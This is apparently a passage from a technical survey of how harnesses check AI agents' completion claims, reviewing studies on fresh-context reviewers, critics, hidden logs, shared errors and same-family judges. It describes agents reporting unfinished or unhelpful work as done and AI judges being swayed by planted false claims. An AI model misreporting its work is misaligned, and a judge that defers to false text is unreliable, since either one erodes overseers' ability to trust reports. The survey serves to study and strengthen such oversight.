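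- *A fresh context.* The reflector starts a new conversation. It may still receive the worker's report or log, but as material to check and not as its own earlier messages.
- *No sight of the worker's account.* The harness withholds the worker's report, its reasoning and usually the whole log. The reflector has only the shop's request and whatever it finds for itself.
- *Information the worker did not supply.* The reflector bases its verdict on something the worker could not have written, such as the payment system's own record.

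A system can have any one of these without the others. Advani's judges had a fresh context, but everything they read came from the run they were judging. A worker that reopens the order record before it reports gets new information, but its earlier reasoning is still in its context.

### A fresh context

The easiest check is to ask the model that did the work to review it in the same session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with review in a new session. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall.

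| Session | What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same, first review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New | The work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session clearly did better than a second review in the old one (*p* = 0.004), and the second review mostly added false alarms. But the new session's small lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over the single review too. Song later excluded one run of the single-review condition because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song could not confirm that they came from the model.

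Some evidence suggests that a fresh context helps. Song cites an experiment in which 14 models often left an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. In Song's own experiment, though, even the new session found only 27% of the planted errors. The best condition in that experiment also would not suit a reflector, because it left out the original request, which a reflector needs to derive the postconditions.

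### Independent review and rechecking

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares rechecking with review on a larger scale. It tests 17 designs and seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software faults to repair), with three trials per task. Some designs only change the text the harness sends to the worker. Four add a separate reviewer, called the critic. It starts in a fresh context with the task and live access to the worker's machine, and it runs its own tests but is not allowed to edit the work. If the critic objects, the worker revises, and the harness accepts the next version without another review. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whichever model did the work.

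The table gives the average gain in tasks solved, in percentage points, and the total cost as a multiple of the cost without any of these designs.

| What the harness does | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the worker at the start to check its work | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminds the worker to check as it goes | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
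| Asks for a recheck while there is time left | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Tells the worker that its work has failed a check | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Sends the work to the critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Four other ways of asking the worker to recheck its work at the end raised scores by at most 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 on SWE-bench. Review is cheap partly because the critic's input price is about a sixth that of Qwen3.7-Max, one of the workers.

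In the fourth row, the harness sends every worker the message "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete", although no such check has taken place. This message alone raised the share of tasks solved by about 6 points on both benchmarks when the harness sent it early enough. So some of the critic's benefit may come from making the worker continue, whatever the critic found.

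On SWE-bench, this could account for most of the gain from review. The averages depend heavily on one worker, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from review. Without Kimi, the average gain calculated from the published figures is 1.9 to 4.8 points for the four review designs and 6.7 for the early made-up rejection, though review still costs about a third less. On Terminal-Bench, the best review design stays ahead with or without Kimi.

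#### What the critic found

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. The worker, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote one, tested it and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed it. The worker fixed the pattern and passed the official test. In a run without a critic, the same model wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the official one.

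In another task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old COBOL accounts program in Python. The Python program passed the worker's own checks on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL program leaves out, so the record was one character too long. The worker reproduced the fault, fixed the number format and passed.

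In both cases the critic ran a test the worker had not thought of and sent back a concrete failure. But finding the flaw in the regular expression did not strictly require a second agent. In another run, MiniMax-M2.5 received the made-up rejection, tried more cases, and found the same flaw itself.

Rechecking can also damage finished work, because the worker can still edit it. Kimi had set up a server that publishes two versions of a web page. When the harness prompted it to recheck, it tested the server by publishing extra lines of text, left them there, and failed the official test. The critic cannot edit the work, which protects against this, but also means that a correct objection is useless if the worker has no time left. In one run, the critic found that a program did not clean up properly after a cancellation, but the 45-minute limit expired before the worker had fixed it.

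#### More critics or more rounds

The same study tried several critics at once and several rounds of review on Terminal-Bench, using one of the four review designs.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
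| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Several critics take less compute than the same number of rounds because the worker gets all the objections together and revises once. The critics do not see one another's findings. The gains are small and vary between workers. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. With about 90 trials per model, a change of two or three points represents only two or three trials.

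All of these figures count solved tasks. They show a reduction in false success only indirectly, because a worker that solves more tasks has fewer unfinished ones to report as done. The best single-critic design in the main comparison solved 64.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the unsolved tasks the critic had approved. A critic could raise the score by making good suggestions and still be poor at judging when to accept the work.

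### Whether to show the reflector the log

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* also uses its four review designs to test whether the critic should see the worker's log. In two designs, the critic received the task and the worker's file changes. In the other two, it also received the full log, including the worker's reasoning. Within each pair, one critic listed the requirements from the task alone ("task-first"), and the other also tried to disprove every claim the worker had made ("claim-guided").

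| Critic | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Task-first, changes only | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Task-first, with the log | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Claim-guided, changes only | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Claim-guided, with the log | 8.4 | 6.1 |

The log helped both kinds of critic on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench it helped one and hurt the other. In the study, people also compared pages, games and other visual work made with and without review by claim-guided critics. People preferred the reviewed version by 21.2 points when the critic saw only the changes and by 13.2 when it also had the log. The gap narrowed when the critic had to look at the rendered result, with margins of 23.8 points without the log and 21.6 with it. One worker, Qwen3.8-Max, raised these averages a lot because its margins were all above 70 points.

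The paper recommends giving the critic the task and the changes by default, without the log, partly because the log raised the critic's own cost by 29–43% on the two coding benchmarks. That is reasonable on cost, but the results do not show that the log generally misleads a critic. Even critics without the log had some information about the worker's activity, because a list of changes shows where the worker made edits and can include its comments. Every critic also had instructions to distrust the worker's claims.

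#### The case for hiding it

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) uses the term "agreement bias" for the tendency of models that judge an agent's run to approve the behaviour they are shown. The designers of StateAct cite this bias as a reason to hide the worker's account from their finish gate.

Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, measured how much a log can sway a judge when the evidence stays the same. Xu generated 109 short video clips from requests for two events, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In 59 of them, the second event never happens. A judge saw 16 frames from a clip and had to say whether the event occurred. Without a log, three open-weight judges from the Qwen family accepted 7–19% of the failed clips. When Xu added a log that reported success, they accepted 78–90%. They still accepted 41–63% when told to use only the frames.

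The log had little effect on stronger models. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 12% of the failed clips without the log and 14% with it, and the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change on the smaller sets that Xu could afford to run. The case for hiding the log therefore depends a good deal on which model does the judging, and the log may be more likely to sway a cheap reflector.

The content of the log matters too. The log above included a false report that a check had found every event present. In a second experiment, the log contained only the plan and the status "success", which means that the video generator had returned a file, whether or not the clip was good. The smallest of the newer judges, with 8 billion parameters, still accepted 72% of 36 failed clips, while the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 25%. When Xu added the smaller judge's verdicts to the log, the larger judge's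 rate rose to 69%, mostly because it adopted the smaller judge's mistakes.

A wrong acceptance at this point also limits what any repair can achieve. Suppose the judge accepts a share *α*₀ of the failed clips at its first look. The harness never sends those clips back, so

share of failed clips eventually repaired ≤ 1 − *α*₀

For the smaller judge, this limit is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. In a simulated repair loop, a worker honestly regenerated every clip the judge rejected. By the end, the judge had passed all the clips, but only 28% were correct.

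To fix this, Xu labels each requirement with the kind of evidence that can settle it and shows the judge only that evidence. The judge uses the frames to check whether the woman drank and the log to check whether the worker wrote a plan first. Under this rule, the share of clips eventually repaired rose from 28% to 86% with the smaller judge. Judges that saw only the log still answered questions about the process correctly 89–100% of the time. For order 1182, the harness would check "the order is cancelled" against the order record alone, and "the worker sent one refund request" against the log.

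#### Live access does not remove the problem

A reflector that can query the environment can still be misled by a false account of the run. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that had the log and live tools. They added one false sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found that it failed (or succeeded). Depending on the judge and the benchmark, this reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right without the sentence.

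In one case the worker had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 were there, and then failed the run in deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had other models classify such reversals. In 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. More querying would probably not have helped, since these judges already had the evidence they needed.

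The experiment used a claim attributed to an expert, and a worker's own "done" should have less effect on the reflector. Brown and colleagues found that a claim had less effect when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge than to an expert. A claim in the middle of the log had roughly half the effect of one in the instructions. False reports of failure also did more harm than false reports of success on four of the five benchmarks. Still, even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

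Wording made the largest difference. Telling the judge that an error was present swayed it far more than asking it to check for the error. Brown and colleagues tested this only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to have the harness turn the worker's claims into questions. The reflector would then receive "Is order 1182 cancelled?" instead of "I cancelled order 1182".

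A direct warning not to defer to earlier verdicts also helped. With the warning, the false sentence reversed 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the same sentence had sometimes led the judge to correct a wrong verdict, and the warning cut those corrections from 30% to 12%. About a third of the corrections came from better investigation, such as a check the judge had previously skipped. The others were lucky, so losing them matters less. Brown and colleagues conclude that a judge should see earlier opinions but credit them only when its own evidence agrees. None of the four remedies they tried achieved this.

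#### Two verdicts instead of one

A reflector that never sees the log cannot trace the worker's claims. One solution is to run two checks, neither of which has access to the other's evidence.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested this on a related problem, detecting whether an agent has done harm, such as stealing a file. One judge read only the log, and another had read-only access to the environment but no log. Of 127 harmful runs on which both judges gave a verdict, the log judge caught 60% and the environment judge 78%. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it caught 86%.

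The judge with both the log and the environment missed more harm than the judge with only the environment. It also made fewer tool calls, averaging 12.6 compared with 24.1 across 150 runs of computer use. A plausible explanation is that it treated the log as sufficient and stopped querying early. On order 1182, a reflector that has just read about the refund in the log may not open the payment record.

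Combining the two verdicts also brings more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the log judge wrongly flagged 6 and the environment judge 14, so flagging every run that either judge flags would produce at least 14 false alarms. In completion checks, this would mean rejecting more finished work. Setia and colleagues did not test completion, and the balance could be different there.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* proposes a milder separation within a single judge. Given little more than the task and perhaps an opening screenshot, the model first writes down what it expects a successful run to look like. It then sees the whole run and judges it against those expectations.

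### Information the worker did not supply

Hiding the worker's account from the reflector helps little if the reflector has no better evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* keeps the worker the same and varies what the evaluator can see. The worker edits a website to increase sign-ups. In each cycle it proposes a change, the evaluator accepts or rejects it, and the harness publishes only accepted changes. A program on a network that the worker cannot reach simulates the visitors and counts sign-ups.

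The study compares three evaluators. The first accepts the work whenever the worker has edited something and claims an improvement. The second is a stronger model that reads the worker's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but cannot see the sign-ups. The third accepts the work only if sign-ups have risen. Each evaluator ran three times, for six cycles each time.

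The main measure is the "progress mirage" rate. Let Δ be the change in sign-ups compared with the published version. Then

mirage rate = (accepted changes with Δ ≤ 0) / (all accepted changes)

In a second task, by contrast, the website had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. For this task, Δ is the change in the number of requirements met.

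| Evaluator | Hidden measure (sign-ups) | Visible measure (five requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own claim | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the files | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Evaluator that reads the measure | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, since that evaluator never accepts a change with Δ ≤ 0. The judge's change from 0.44 to 0.00 is the informative result. A fresh judge made no wrong acceptances when the files contained everything needed for a verdict. When some of that information was missing, it accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups. It also rejected three of eight real improvements, so it was not simply too lenient. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few cycles, and the rate in single repetitions ranged from 0.33 to 0.67.

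The judge's mistakes were reasonable. For example, it approved a tidy new banner with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. The simulated visitors follow a fixed formula based on features such as page size and text length. The judge could measure these features but could not know how much weight the formula gave each one. Real visitors might have liked the banner. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether models are good judges of websites, but it does show that a judge can read carefully and still be wrong because it lacks a fact recorded elsewhere.

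The outside measure can also be too narrow. In one cycle, the worker removed the email confirmation step from sign-up. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified sign-ups. The study counts this rejection as an error because sign-ups rose, though a real business might well agree with the judge.

The result for the worker's own claims means less than it seems to, because the worker called every change it made to the sign-up site an improvement and the evaluator checked nothing. The rate is therefore just the share of changes that did not help. On the visible task, the worker kept polishing the text after it had met all five requirements, though it could presumably have counted them if the harness had prompted it to. The 0.50 shows that an unchecked claim is useless as a gate even when checking would be easy.

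The wrong acceptances on the sign-up task did lasting damage. The site that relied on the worker's claims started at an average of 33 sign-ups, rose to 95, and then fell to 77. The site that relied on the judge ended at 87, and the one that used the real count ended at 113. In a further test, the evaluator with access to the count told the worker only "accepted" or "rejected", without the numbers, and the site still reached 110. The benefit therefore seems to come from the decisions rather than the extra information.

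A reflector that only reads the worker's report cannot see the status of order 1182, but one query to the order record would show it. This works only if the worker could not have produced the evidence itself, so the researchers checked before every run that the worker could not reach the sign-up count.

### A gate with all three kinds of separation

The finish gate in *StateAct* combines all three. It must find the result using only the instruction and the machine, without a list of expected values. It also may not accept evidence that exists only in a side file the worker created, because the worker could otherwise use such a file to supply the gate's evidence.

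In one example, the worker had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder had a complete copy, but the calendar's own store had only eight events. The gate opened the store and rejected the work.

The designers tested the system on 108 long desktop tasks from OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. The worker tried to finish 105 of them. The table compares the gate's last verdict on each with the benchmark's official result, where "incomplete" includes work that earned partial credit.

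| Gate's last verdict | Complete | Incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 | 96 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 76 | 105 |

The gate almost never rejected complete work, and eight of its nine final rejections were right. But it accepted 68 of the 76 incomplete results, or 89%. Acceptance was nearly uninformative, since 29% of the accepted work was complete, compared with 28% of all the work that reached the gate.

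These counts leave out the gate's earlier verdicts, which were more useful. Within its limit of three rounds, the gate sent work back at least once on 28 tasks, and the system fully completed six of them. With the gate switched off, the system completed 25 tasks instead of 29, and its average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. A difference of four tasks is too small to rule out chance, and some of the benefit may again come from making the worker continue.

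Since the gate was never given the worker's account, persuasive wording cannot explain the 68 false acceptances. The designers attribute only 14 of them to faults that could have been caught by checking that the files existed, were in the right place and had the right format. Most of the others involved wrong values, which the gate could detect only by working out the right ones from the same sources. It sometimes succeeded, as when it worked out the statuses of 40 sales contacts again and found one that the worker had taken from an outdated record. More often it interpreted the sources as the worker had and reached the same wrong answer.

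## Errors that worker and reflector share

StateAct's gate never saw the worker's account, yet it often reached the same wrong answer by itself. A reflector on order 1182 could do the same. Suppose the worker does send a cancellation, but the parcel has already left the warehouse. The shop's system marks both shipped and cancelled orders as "closed". The worker reads "closed" and reports that it has cancelled the order. The reflector opens the record itself, reads "closed" and also concludes that the order was cancelled.

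Two pieces of work that rest on the same misunderstanding fail in the same places. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that agents produce, calls this a common-mode failure. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not adopt the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code. Two copies of one model share their training, even if the second starts with a fresh context. Checks written as ordinary code can have the same fault. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a model can overlook a case when it writes a program and overlook it again when it writes the test.

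### What a shared error does to an acceptance

Suppose a share *c* of the worker's completion claims is true, and the reflector passes true claims at rate *t* and false ones at rate *f*. Then the probability that an accepted claim is true is

P(true | accepted) = *ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all claims that are true and accepted. The denominator is that share plus the share of all claims that are false and accepted.

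For example, suppose 70% of the worker's claims are true (*c* = 0.7), and the reflector accepts 95% of true claims (*t* = 0.95) and 20% of false ones (*f* = 0.2). Of 1,000 claims, the reflector accepts 665 true ones and 60 false ones, so an accepted claim is true with probability 665/725, or about 0.92.

Now suppose the reflector makes the same mistake as the worker in half of the worker's false claims, such as the misread "closed", and always accepts those claims. It still catches 80% of the other half, so *f* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It now accepts 180 false claims, and the probability that an accepted report is true falls to 665/845, or about 0.79. The share of accepted reports that are false rises from 8% to 21%, although the reflector is as good as before at catching errors it does not share.

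If *f* equals *t*, the formula gives *c*, so an acceptance gives the shop no new information. StateAct's gate came close to this, with *t* = 0.97 and *f* = 0.89.

The formula also shows why researchers should measure *f* on the worker's own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still pass many of the errors its own worker tends to make. Sauron's 97% detection rate comes from planted faults, so it doesn't measure how many blind spots Sauron would share with a worker that runs on the same model.

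### Models that judge their own errors

Early work on self-correction found that having a model review its own answers was not enough to correct its errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 200 school maths problems, reviewed its answers and then answered again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

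Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the harness used the correct answers to decide when GPT-4 should stop. Some of this gain was guaranteed, because the model could not change an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues traced the improvements in several earlier studies, including Reflexion, to this kind of outside help. The models are now three years old and had no tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reflectors. The experiment is mainly useful because it separates the effect of reviewing an answer from the effect of receiving new information, which earlier work had mixed together.

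#### Similar models make lenient judges

Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem if the two models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with its own definitions of observed and expected agreement. The observed agreement *a*ₒ is the average probability that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question. The expected agreement *a*ₑ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If each question has *m* options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

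*a*ₑ = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) / (*m* − 1)

For example, two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on five-option questions agree on 65% of them. If two real models of that accuracy agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. The adjustment matters because two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which some older measures do not.

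Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the correlation came from accuracy, since more accurate models deserve higher marks. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

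They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Two leading models from different companies may therefore not fail independently. But the results are correlations, the models are from 2024 or earlier, and the judges relied on their own knowledge, which matters less for a judge that can open the order record.

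#### Accepting one's own wrong answers

A judge might accept its own model's errors because it is lenient with all models, or because those errors are hard to spot. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis allowed for differences in how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

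All six judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. Having written the answer multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.3 to 8.5, depending on the model. A judge that would accept half of a comparable set of errors from other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The judges were also lenient in general, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average.

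Hiding the earlier answer from the judge did not prevent shared errors. When Jin and colleagues asked models to solve a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the models repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time. These models were small and had no tools, so a strong reflector with access to the records may do much better.

### VeriHarness

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, tried to get useful checks from a verifier that has the same model and tools as the worker. The tasks are long office jobs, such as writing a legal memo or completing a financial workbook. The worker attempts each task ten separate times. The verifier can read all ten attempts, open the source files and run code, but it has no reference answer or grading criteria. It selects one attempt and may revise it.

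The work is divided among three contexts of the same model:

- The *disagreement resolver* looks for claims on which the attempts differ. It chooses a check that should separate the competing values and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. If every value is wrong, it may record a new one, but only if the evidence establishes it.
- The *consensus challenger* examines claims on which all the attempts agree. It has no competing value to test, so it must first think of a way the claim could be wrong. It also looks for requirements that every attempt has missed.
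- The *adjudicator* receives the task, the attempts and both sets of findings. It picks the attempt with the fewest proven defects, lists the changes to make, and marks any claim that remains unsettled.

The resolver and the challenger do not see each other's findings. All three can use a library of 18 "skills", short guides to reading and checking particular kinds of document.

In the paper's worked example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. All three label the figure as US dollars, so a majority vote would have returned 100 million US dollars. The resolver checks the version history and settles on 120 million. The challenger checks the currency in the source and finds that the figure is in euros.

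#### What environment access added

The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that reads all ten attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Same judge with environment access | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Pairwise comparison on separate criteria, reading only | 49.5 | 51.2 |
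| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the official grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

With Flash, the judge with environment access gained 2.2 points over a single attempt, half of VeriHarness's selection gain of 4.4. With Opus, it gained 2.0 points, compared with VeriHarness's 4.1. The more careful of the reading methods did about as well as this judge, so access to the files helped little unless the verifier had a plan for using it. Even VeriHarness achieved less than a third of the gain that perfect selection would have produced.

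Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the full system, keeping the revision step.

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Resolver and challenger in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| No skill library | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |

The resolver contributed more than the challenger with both models. People wrote the skills, which mattered about as much as the challenger, so the system had some help from outside the model. Selection with Opus cost $3.92 per task, and selection with revision cost several times that, in addition to the cost of the ten attempts.

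#### When all ten attempts agree

The grades for individual claims show how unreliable agreement can be. Zhang and colleagues compared ten attempts by Opus on each of 434 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting work. They measured disagreement about a claim by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *π*(*v*) log *π*(*v*)

where *π*(*v*) is the share of attempts that give the value *v*. If all ten agree, *H* = 0. This was the case for 917 of the 1,692 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. Leaving out a required item also counted as a value, so ten identical omissions were an agreement. On the other 775 claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

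In VeriHarness, selecting among attempts raised the score over the average attempt by 6.1 points on 262 tasks with disputed answers, but by only 0.6 points on 154 tasks with unanimous answers. A gain near zero was almost inevitable on the unanimous tasks, because choosing among ten attempts with the same answer cannot correct that answer. The challenger can fix a shared error only through revision, so the 0.6-point gain does not measure the challenger's value.

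The challenger never refuted a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it upheld many that all ten got wrong. In about 70% of these, it checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step. The model tended to stop checking at the same point where it had stopped working. On order 1182, this would be like confirming that the customer paid $245 but missing that the refund went to the wrong card.

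Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model write new skills from its failures. The model started with an empty skill library, and the skills it wrote raised scores on unseen tasks by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, it added the same warning that a recalculation matching the attempts does not confirm them. It needed the official grader's verdicts on the development tasks to learn this. The model therefore relied on outside feedback, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but here the benefit carried over to tasks without a grader.

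### Checking a single attempt

A reflector usually has only one report to check. With a single attempt, *π* is 1 for the only value, so *H* = 0 for every claim, just as it would be if several attempts had all agreed. The resolver has nothing to compare, so the reflector has to do the challenger's harder job of guessing what could be wrong.

VeriHarness's gains do not carry over directly to a reflector that checks a single attempt. Even the challenger-only version is a poor guide, because its adjudicator still chose from ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system on single attempts.

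For some tasks, the harness could have the worker make more attempts. The worker can safely create ten versions of a workbook in separate copies of a folder, but ten attempts at a refund could send the customer $2,450. To test refunds safely, the shop would need a simulated copy of its systems, and the worker might still misread "closed" in every attempt.

The reflector could also create a disagreement by working out its own answer before it sees the worker's, as StateAct's gate did with the sales contacts. But Jin and colleagues' 79% figure suggests that a reflector running on the same model as the worker will often repeat the worker's mistake. The two answers will then match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

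When the two answers do differ, a narrow test can decide between them. Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, turns the difference into a neutral question about the image. A model answers it in a fresh context without seeing either answer, and the method keeps the original answer only if this observation supports it. The false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. A simpler trial version caught 24% of false acceptances but also overturned 12% of correct acceptances, so a test like this still causes some false rejections.

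The closed order may have been cancelled or shipped. Asking again whether it was cancelled would probably lead to the same misreading. It would be better to check whether the carrier has scanned the parcel, since the answer differs between the two cases, but the reflector will do this only if it has considered that the order may have shipped.

### A reflector from another model family

A different model might think of it, because its blind spots may differ. A clean test would change only the reflector's model and keep the worker, its errors and the reflector's tools the same. Several of the following experiments do part of this, but none does all of it with live access to an environment.

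*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, with 37 models and nine sets of questions, including Sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. It defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, or P(true | accepted) − *c* in the notation of the acceptance formula. In the illustrative example, the gain is about 22 points without shared errors and about 9 with them.

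Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying those of models in the same family, and most from verifying those of other families. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers were more similar to their own. The strongest models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

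Some of the advantage across families may come from differences in ability. A strong model that judges other families sees many answers from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may contain more obvious errors. Jin and colleagues allowed for such differences and still found that models favour their own errors, so ability probably does not explain the whole effect. The kind of task also matters, since Sudoku solutions are much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

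#### Small tests on agents and their work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, with planted errors, from the earlier study of fresh contexts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher than Claude did on its own.

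This experiment also could not show the full effect of shared errors, because Song had planted the mistakes that Claude was looking for in its own work. Claude is most likely to miss mistakes it would have made itself.

*RubricRefine* (2026) tested verifiers on a worker's own mistakes. GPT-4.1 planned tool calls, and a verifier scored each plan against a checklist and had it repaired before execution. The agent completed 86.1% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier and 85.2% with GPT-4.1 itself. Three trials of one pairing are too few to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm from using a different model as the verifier.

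The critic in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* ran on a Qwen model, and so did two of the seven workers. If a critic were useless to workers from its own model family, these two should have gained least. The table gives the average gain across the four review designs in percentage points, calculated from the published figures.

| Workers | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
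| Two Qwen models | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Five models from other families | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The Qwen workers have the higher figure on Terminal-Bench, while the other families lead on SWE-bench. The Terminal-Bench figure is weak evidence about the critic, since the same two Qwen workers gained 13.8 points there when the harness just asked them to recheck their work before finishing. On SWE-bench, most of the other families' lead comes from Kimi. The study was not designed to test family effects, and it found no consistent sign of one.

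#### Favouring the family's style

Models that judge customer-service agents favor their own model families. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how agents handled complaints, and each gave its own family the largest advantage. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a seven-point scale. Claude generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. This could be because Claude was too generous to Claude agents or because GPT-5.5 was too harsh on them. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. They were scoring quality of service, which depends partly on style. There is less room for preference when a reflector checks whether an order record is marked "cancelled".

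#### How different are the errors of different models?

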